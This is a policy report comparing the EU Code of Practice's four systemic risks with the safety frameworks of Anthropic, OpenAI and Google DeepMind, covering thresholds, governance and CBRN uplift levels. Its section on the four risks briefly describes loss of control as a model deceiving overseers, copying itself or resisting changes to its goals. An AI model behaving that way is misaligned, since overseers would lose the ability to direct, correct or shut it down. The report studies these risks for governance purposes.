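# The EU Code of Practice's four systemic risks compared with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

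## The Code, its four risks and the companies' documents

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) deals with the most serious risks from the most advanced models. It lists four that every company signing it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

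Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), had already listed dangerous capabilities in voluntary policies. They have since revised those lists, and two of the three have added a second document for regulators. These five documents differ from the Code over which risks get a threshold, and a company's two documents can also differ from each other on this.

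### What the law requires and what a signature does

The underlying duties come from the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, and apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate their systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against theft and intrusion.

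The Act leaves most of the method open, and the Code specifies it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the Code, includes a statement in which the experts who chaired the drafting explained their assumptions. They expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They also worried that the compute threshold would no longer single out frontier models, since by some estimates hundreds of models would pass it within a few years.

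A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose models, receives the signatories' frameworks and model reports. A company that does not sign must still meet every duty in the Act and show that it does so by some other adequate means. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Alexander Zacherl's web edition, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find a signatory that follows the Code in breach of the Act.

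Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the Code. Anthropic had announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which still commits it to addressing the four risks, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

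A signatory must first produce a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and set "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of risk defined at least partly by what a model can do. It must describe the safety and security measures each tier would need, and estimate, with reasons, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also set out who inside the company is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in a decision to go ahead.

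The company has to confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a covered model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Before release, it runs a full assessment: it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Lighter tests continue through the model's life. The company sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

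Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. Outsiders can therefore compare only what the companies chose to make public, and something missing from a public text may still be in the version the AI Office holds.

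### The four risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists the four "specified systemic risks", which are fixed in advance. Signatories must also conduct their own structured search for others.

CBRN covers the risk that a model helps cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model could enable more people to carry out such an attack and a capable attacker to do more damage.

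Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The danger comes from the model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its overseers, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.

Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated computer attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model might find security holes automatically, write the code that exploits them, or let a small group run many attacks at once.

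Harmful manipulation is the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what people believe or do. The Code's entry covers influence over large populations or over decision-makers in high-stakes positions, not an ordinary misleading advertisement.

CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation mostly involve a person misusing a model. Loss of control can occur without a malicious person, and the companies divide it up in more varied ways than the other three risks.

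### The voluntary policies

Each of the three companies has set itself a safety framework, and all three frameworks share the same basic idea. The company describes a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous without stronger safeguards (a capability threshold), tests its models against that level, and states what it will do as a model gets close. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all more than a year before the Code.

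Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current version when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026. Anthropic's version history shows that it is the ninth version in under three years and the fifth in 2026. The largest change was version 3.0, a complete rewrite released in February 2026. Since then, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

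The RSP has four thresholds. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and another covers models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with so much access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. The fourth covers systems that can automate or dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, of which Anthropic tests AI research first.

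OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is by far the oldest of the current texts, with version 2 dating from 15 April 2025, almost three months before the Code. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests these capabilities for every covered deployment and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. It also studies Research Categories, which do not meet its criteria for tracking. These include nuclear and radiological risks and a model's ability to undermine safeguards. Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version, but OpenAI dropped it in the revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

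OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, despite the framework's age. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that under the framework OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. The date is five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began and more than two months after OpenAI published its document for regulators.

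Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April. It covers three domains of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation) and a fourth that combines machine-learning research with misalignment (models acting against human intentions). Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has so far set TCLs for CBRN and misalignment, and the framework allows for more.

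### The compliance frameworks

Until late 2025, one document from each company was enough for a comparison with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared the Code with version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google's framework. Anthropic's and Google's documents have changed since then, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a compliance framework, a separate document for meeting legal duties.

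Anthropic acted first, and the immediate reason was a Californian law. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to serve "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The RSP was to remain its voluntary policy, setting out what Anthropic considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

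The RSP gives a fuller reason for the split. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest and not "expand it to address every obligation we face". The RSP also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, while the compliance documents use statutory definitions with specific thresholds.

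The new framework's list of risks has already grown. In the December 2025 announcement, Anthropic listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and "AI sabotage and loss of control", but not manipulation. By 23 July 2026, when Anthropic updated its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, the description also included harmful manipulation. The list then had the same four headings as the Code. Anthropic does not cite the Code as the reason in its description, but it is the most likely one, since the Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

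OpenAI published its counterpart, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 and was more explicit about its legal purpose. The document is both the framework that the Californian law requires of the company and, under the Code, the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. The word "summary" implies that a fuller text exists. The document uses all four of the Code's risks as its categories.

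When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it described the older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so the two documents may not cover the same models.

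Google has kept one document, the Frontier Safety Framework, which contains both its thresholds and its risk-management process, from identifying a risk to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers can therefore check in one place whether Google has a threshold for cyber attacks. For Anthropic, the answer depends on the document, because the RSP has no cyber threshold but the compliance framework includes cyber offence among its assessed risks.

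The choice of document also matters legally, because SB 53 obliges a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that legislation keeps safety commitments from being "abandoned quietly later", but the document it published under the law is its compliance framework. The RSP, which sets out Anthropic's own view of the worst dangers, remains voluntary, and the company can rewrite it with its board's approval.

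### Which risks have thresholds

In the table, "thresholds set" means that a document describes at least one capability level for that risk. The steps the company must then take vary widely.

The Code's CBRN entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google sets its CBRN levels for all four together. The thresholds in Anthropic's RSP and both of OpenAI's documents cover only chemical and biological weapons, although OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the full CBRN heading. OpenAI is still researching threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

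None of the voluntary policies has a threshold called "loss of control", so the table cells for that risk use the nearest equivalents: Anthropic's thresholds for misaligned systems and automated research, OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement, and Google's levels for stealth and for machine-learning research. OpenAI's compliance framework uses the Code's term and sets three tiers, but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

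The manipulation row has the least settled entries. Google's threshold is explicitly exploratory. OpenAI's compliance framework has a heading for manipulation in its chapter on risk tiers, but no tiers under it. Anthropic's cell is the hardest to fill. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities against these risk categories", and manipulation is now one of the categories. But this wording is unchanged from the December 2025 announcement, when manipulation was not on the list, so it is weak evidence that manipulation has its own tiers. The other three cells in Anthropic's column are based on the same description, but those risks were on the list in December 2025.

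| Risk in the Code | Anthropic: RSP v3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, since extended) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Google: Frontier Safety Framework v3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Thresholds set (chemical and biological only) | Thresholds set, by Anthropic's description | Thresholds set (chemical and biological only) | Thresholds set (chemical and biological only) | Thresholds set |
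| Loss of control | Thresholds set, under other names | Thresholds set, by Anthropic's description | Thresholds set (AI self-improvement only) | Thresholds set (partly exploratory) | Thresholds set, under other names |
| Cyber offence | Absent | Thresholds set, by Anthropic's description | Thresholds set | Thresholds set | Thresholds set |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Named; thresholds unclear | Absent | Named without thresholds | Thresholds set (exploratory) |

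## What puts a risk on each list, and what follows

Two frameworks can list the same risk but require very different responses once a model becomes dangerous. Depending on the framework, the company may have to halt development, hold back a release, or publicly explain why it went ahead.

### Getting onto the list

Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory to the Code must identify all four specified risks for every covered model, without applying any criteria for inclusion. The recitals allow the signatory to match the depth of each assessment to the size of the risk. A model with little knowledge of chemistry may therefore need only a short CBRN assessment, but the signatory cannot skip it.

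Measure 2.1 also requires the company to look for other systemic risks. The company lists candidates using the broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then considers the nature and sources of each candidate and decides which ones are systemic. The company therefore has discretion over which risks it adds to the Code's four, but it cannot remove any of those four.

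OpenAI begins with an empty list. A capability becomes a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the area contains a believable threat model (an account of who could do what, and how) that ends in severe harm.
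- **Net new:** people could not have brought about the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Severity is only one of the five criteria, so a severe risk can still be left off the list if nobody has a good test for it or if the harm builds up slowly enough for society to respond. OpenAI relied on these criteria when it dropped persuasion in April 2025. Neither reason would excuse a signatory of the Code from assessing one of the four specified risks. The Code's recitals cite the precautionary principle for cases where poor data prevent a complete assessment.

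OpenAI's Research Categories do not meet these criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them and may promote the categories later, but until then it sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

Google says it considers a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies and outside research, and has settled on four domains where it thinks significant or severe harm is most likely. It says it will keep looking for others, but it publishes no criteria like OpenAI's.

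The RSP doesn't set a test for adding a risk to its list either. Instead, Anthropic publishes assessments called Risk Reports every three to six months, and each must state the criteria Anthropic used to choose the risks it assessed.

Without a published test, a developer can drop a risk from its list with little explanation. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations in its February 2026 rewrite without giving a reason. Cyber had never been a formal category in the RSP, only a capability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to end in catastrophe.

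### From a named risk to a threshold

Under the Code, listing a risk starts a fixed sequence of work. Measure 2.2 calls for scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, a scenario might involve a criminal gang using the model to break into a water company's control systems.

The company then gathers evidence. Some of it does not depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts (Measure 3.1). Measure 3.2 adds model evaluations of at least state-of-the-art quality. These can examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its effects. Part of the testing must be open-ended, so the company has a chance of finding behaviour it did not think to look for.

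The company uses the scenarios and the evidence to model the risk (Measure 3.3) and must estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. There is an exception for models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a comparable model.

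Measure 4.1 turns the analysis into thresholds by requiring the signatory to define systemic risk tiers for each risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached. Tiers can include measures other than capabilities, such as propensities or risk estimates.

The tier rule has one exception. If tiers do not suit a risk outside the Code's four, the signatory may use other criteria to decide whether that risk is acceptable. For example, a company that identified a new risk to financial markets could set another standard for it, but the company would still need tiers for manipulation, however hard manipulation is to measure. OpenAI's public compliance framework nevertheless contains no manipulation tiers.

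The requirement for an unreached tier means that a company must add a new tier when one of its models reaches the highest. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. That threshold is described in almost the same words as Tier 3, the top cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Astra therefore appears to have reached the top of both scales, and Measure 4.1 obliges OpenAI to define a further tier. The May text has none, but OpenAI may have added one since, or included one in the fuller version that goes to the AI Office.

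OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for example by letting more people do something that experts can already do. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and can follow them with deeper studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges the evidence as a whole rather than relying on test scores alone.

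Google derives its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so. That minimum becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Testing can miss a model's capabilities, and the frameworks allow for this in different ways. When signatories of the Code decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its CCLs. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out.

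The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. For its High threshold for biological and chemical risks, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model will usually show less uplift against the 2023 baseline, since people could already get some help from AI by then. But all three baselines are fixed, so a capability does not stop counting as dangerous just because other companies' models have it too.

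Anthropic's thresholds are prose descriptions, and the RSP does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one. Anthropic says it cannot give such detail at this stage of AI development. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore often open to argument. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

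The RSP's threshold for automated research also differs from the Code's systemic risk tiers, which have to describe what a model can do. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect that the pace of AI progress will double, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment, made with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can concern the company's overall progress.

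### When a model crosses a threshold

Measure 4.2 of the Code is strict as written. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it.

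The weak point is that the signatory writes its own definition of "acceptable", though it must justify that definition in a framework that the AI Office receives unredacted within five business days. In the Model Report, the signatory must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It must assess the overall risk as well as each risk separately, so finding each of the four acceptable is not enough.

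OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements for each threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs suitable security during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. The requirements also vary by category. At High, OpenAI requires strong security and safeguards against misuse for biological and chemical capabilities, but its guideline for AI self-improvement is strong security alone.

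A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI's guideline in all three categories is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first applied this rule to Astra. It warned about the model's cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026, and on 18 August it announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

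OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had by then "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions.

The Critical threshold therefore did slow OpenAI down, but a halt under the Preparedness Framework ends when OpenAI itself is satisfied with the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. The framework was also changing. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. As Constantin reported, the company announced a rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra.

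Google's framework has no equivalent halt. When a model reaches a CCL, Google applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable). An internal governance body must approve the result before external release. A model at a TCL, Google's lower threshold, goes through a similar process without the safety case.

For misuse risks, these steps apply only to external releases. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally as long as it considers the model's weights secure enough. The weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. For machine-learning research and misalignment, Google also requires approval for high-risk internal uses, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company.

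The RSP has changed the most in this respect. Williams and Freund explain that earlier versions tied each capability level to required safeguards and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place. An escape clause would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped the implied pause.

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists both its own plans and its recommendations for the industry, and the two can differ widely. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more dangerous. This would probably require security at RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to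 more potential uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in some circumstances. It would do so if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would also do so if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Outside these cases it would "strongly consider" pausing, which is not a commitment.

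Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their argument for honesty is persuasive, but readers of the RSP can no longer assume that Anthropic will hold back a model that crosses a threshold.

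Competitors' behaviour can affect the outcome at all three companies:

- **OpenAI** may relax its safeguards if another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, remain more protective than that developer and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.
- **Google** can count the availability of similar, poorly protected models as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk.
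- **Anthropic** can go ahead despite high risk across the industry if it explains why in a Risk Report. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must both approve the report.

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 contain no such allowance. A signatory could try to write one into its own definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office. An argument in a Risk Report that a model's benefits outweigh a high level of risk would not be enough on its own, because the test in Measure 4.2 is whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's one concession to the state of the market is that its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

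### How much harm counts

The words "severe", "systemic" and "catastrophic" appear throughout these documents, but only OpenAI has published figures for them, and it uses two different sets.

In the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for economic damage.

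The lower figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, one of the laws the newer document is meant to satisfy. OpenAI says its definition of systemic risk includes harm on this scale but doesn't set it as a strict minimum, so election interference, for example, could count even if it killed nobody.

The Code gives no number. One of its example risk estimates is a table of probability against damage in euros, but the amounts are placeholders ("X-Y EUR"). Google does not put a figure on "severe" or "significant" either, so it must judge for itself where the boundary between its two kinds of threshold lies.

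The plain-language definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's RSP also contains no numbers. The RSP comes closest to specifying a scale in its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, a pandemic that killed millions.

To see the differences, suppose attackers use a model to shut down a regional power grid in winter, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion of damage.

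| Document | Does the attack reach the document's level of harm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | There is no set level | Signatories must assess cyber offence in any case and judge the severity themselves |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | No | Both figures are far too low, unless thousands more people suffered grave injuries |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Deaths are six times the stated figure and damage is five times |
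| Google: Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | Google has not put a figure on "severe" |
| Anthropic: RSP | No | The attack does not threaten humanity's survival or destabilise global systems |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Probably | By Anthropic's description, it uses the legal definitions, and the attack exceeds the figures in SB 53 |

OpenAI could still act on a model capable of such an attack, despite the "no" for the Preparedness Framework. Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category because worse attacks are plausible, and a model that could help shut down a power grid might well have reached High. OpenAI also has safeguards outside the framework for lesser harms. The definition matters more when OpenAI decides what to track. If the worst plausible outcome in some area were 300 deaths and $5 billion in damage, the area would fail the severity criterion and OpenAI would not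 track it, though it would still fall within the Frontier Governance Framework.

Whether Google's framework covers an attack could depend on the weapon. If Google considered the power-grid attack significant but not severe, none of its thresholds would be designed to cover it, because Google has no TCL for cyber. It does have a TCL for CBRN, so a chemical attack with the same death toll could fall under that lower threshold.

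Under the Code, the company would be expected to consider attacks of this kind in its scenarios and severity estimate before release. Two signatories could reach the same estimate but disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. If the attack happened, it could also force the company to reassess its whole framework before the usual twelve-month review. Measure 1.3 requires this when a serious incident is likely to indicate that the risks from one of the company's models are not acceptable.

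## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons that closely match the Code's CBRN entry. The match is weaker for nuclear and radiological weapons. Google's thresholds include them, but OpenAI's and those in Anthropic's current RSP do not. The Code's entry also covers accidents, while the companies wrote their thresholds with attackers in mind.

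### The Code's entry

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the entry on these risks covers models that could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. It applies to every stage from design and acquisition to release and use, and to dangerous materials as well as finished weapons.

The entry does not specify how much help is too much, who would have to receive it, or what to compare the model with. Signatories settle those questions when they define their systemic risk tiers. They have less freedom in testing, because Appendix 3.2 requires them to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in their own risk scenarios could. A company whose scenarios involve expert teams therefore cannot rely on asking the model a few simple questions.

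Safeguards are difficult to design for biology because vaccine developers and attackers can use the same knowledge. The Code's recitals use biology as their example of the need for precise safeguards, which should reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine.

### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

The table includes Anthropic's current thresholds and those from version 2.2 of the RSP, which was in force when the Code appeared. OpenAI's thresholds have barely changed since April 2025. Tiers 2 and 3 of its Frontier Governance Framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

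| Threshold | Weapons | Who the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, or Tier 2 | Biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI: Critical, or Tier 3 | Biological and chemical | Experts | Developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| OpenAI: Critical, or Tier 3 (alternative test) | Biological | Nobody, since the model works without human intervention | Completing the full production cycle of a regulated or new threat |
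| Google: CBRN TCL (April 2026) | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that cause significant but not severe harm |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 (RSP 2.2, May 2025) | All four | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining weapons and deploying them |
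| Anthropic: CBRN-4 (RSP 2.2, May 2025) | All four | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Much stronger weapons development, for example through new designs |
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons (RSP 3.4, July 2026) | Biological and chemical | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining potentially catastrophic weapons and deploying them |
| Anthropic: novel weapons (RSP 3.4, July 2026) | Biological and chemical | Well-resourced teams | Developing and deploying new weapons without a world-leading specialist |

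OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for novices and known weapons and another for more capable actors and new weapons. These thresholds roughly match the two parts of the Code's entry, which covers lower barriers and greater impact. OpenAI expects a model at its High threshold to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. At its Critical threshold, it fears a new agent that could kill millions of people and is as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top category.

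The compliance framework adds a lower level, Tier 1, for models that offer little more than a search engine does or give experts minor help. In OpenAI's examples, a Tier 1 model may still give step-by-step guidance. A model reaches Tier 2 when its help is like talking to a specialist and would let a novice succeed.

Google's CBRN uplift level 1 uses a single measure, expected harm, to cover both parts of the Code's entry. Expected harm rises if attacks become more likely or more destructive, so Google does not need to separate known weapons from new ones. But the level applies only to actors with low to medium resources, so a model that helped a state improve an existing weapons programme could increase the impact of an attack, as the Code describes, without reaching Google's threshold.

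Google also bases its security recommendation for model weights on the attackers' limited resources. It recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but not against the most capable states. Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, but argues that the actors who would gain the most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument is incomplete because a more capable thief could steal the weights and then publish or sell them.

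Anthropic has changed its thresholds the most. CBRN-3 compared an attacker who had full access to the model with one who had only the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumed both had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Its current threshold for non-novel weapons is almost the same as CBRN-3, but it covers a narrower range of weapons and requires that they have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

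The higher threshold has changed more than the lower one. CBRN-4 concerned state programmes, while the current version concerns a team that Anthropic considers realistic for an attacker, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from top universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets that team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

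Anthropic introduced this test in version 3.3 of the RSP on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, whereas a model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but places the models below the new, higher threshold.

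The Code's wording is closer to the old test than the new one. Under the Code, a model that significantly increases the impact of an attack presents a CBRN risk even if it cannot replace an expert. Anthropic may still set its highest tier above that point, but it must then show that the risk from models below the tier is acceptable.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test less for chemical weapons than for biological ones. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Its tests cover five stages in creating a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, which is close to the range of stages in the Code. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes human-run tests for both kinds of weapon, but its automated tests for this risk are all biological.

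### Thresholds that Anthropic's models have reached

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before the Code appeared. They were meant to prevent misuse and stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had already decided to use them for its next leading model, even if it had not established that they were necessary. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the tests focused on biological risks and could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of uplift ASL-3 was designed for.

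Anthropic's 2026 system cards call the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same result for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, but considered the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The looser wording of the novel-weapons threshold was in force until two weeks before that release. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the older threshold, though we can't tell from the timing why Anthropic changed it.

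The card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, explains that Anthropic finds it difficult to be fully confident that any model has crossed CB-1, so it treats its leading models as if they had. The protections include classifiers (separate programs that check conversations for signs of misuse), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model weights. With these in place, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low "but still not negligible".

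Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 because the model was weak at producing new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Anthropic still restricted the model's help with some sensitive biological research, as it had for Mythos 5. Vetted life scientists can apply for a version with fewer of these restrictions.

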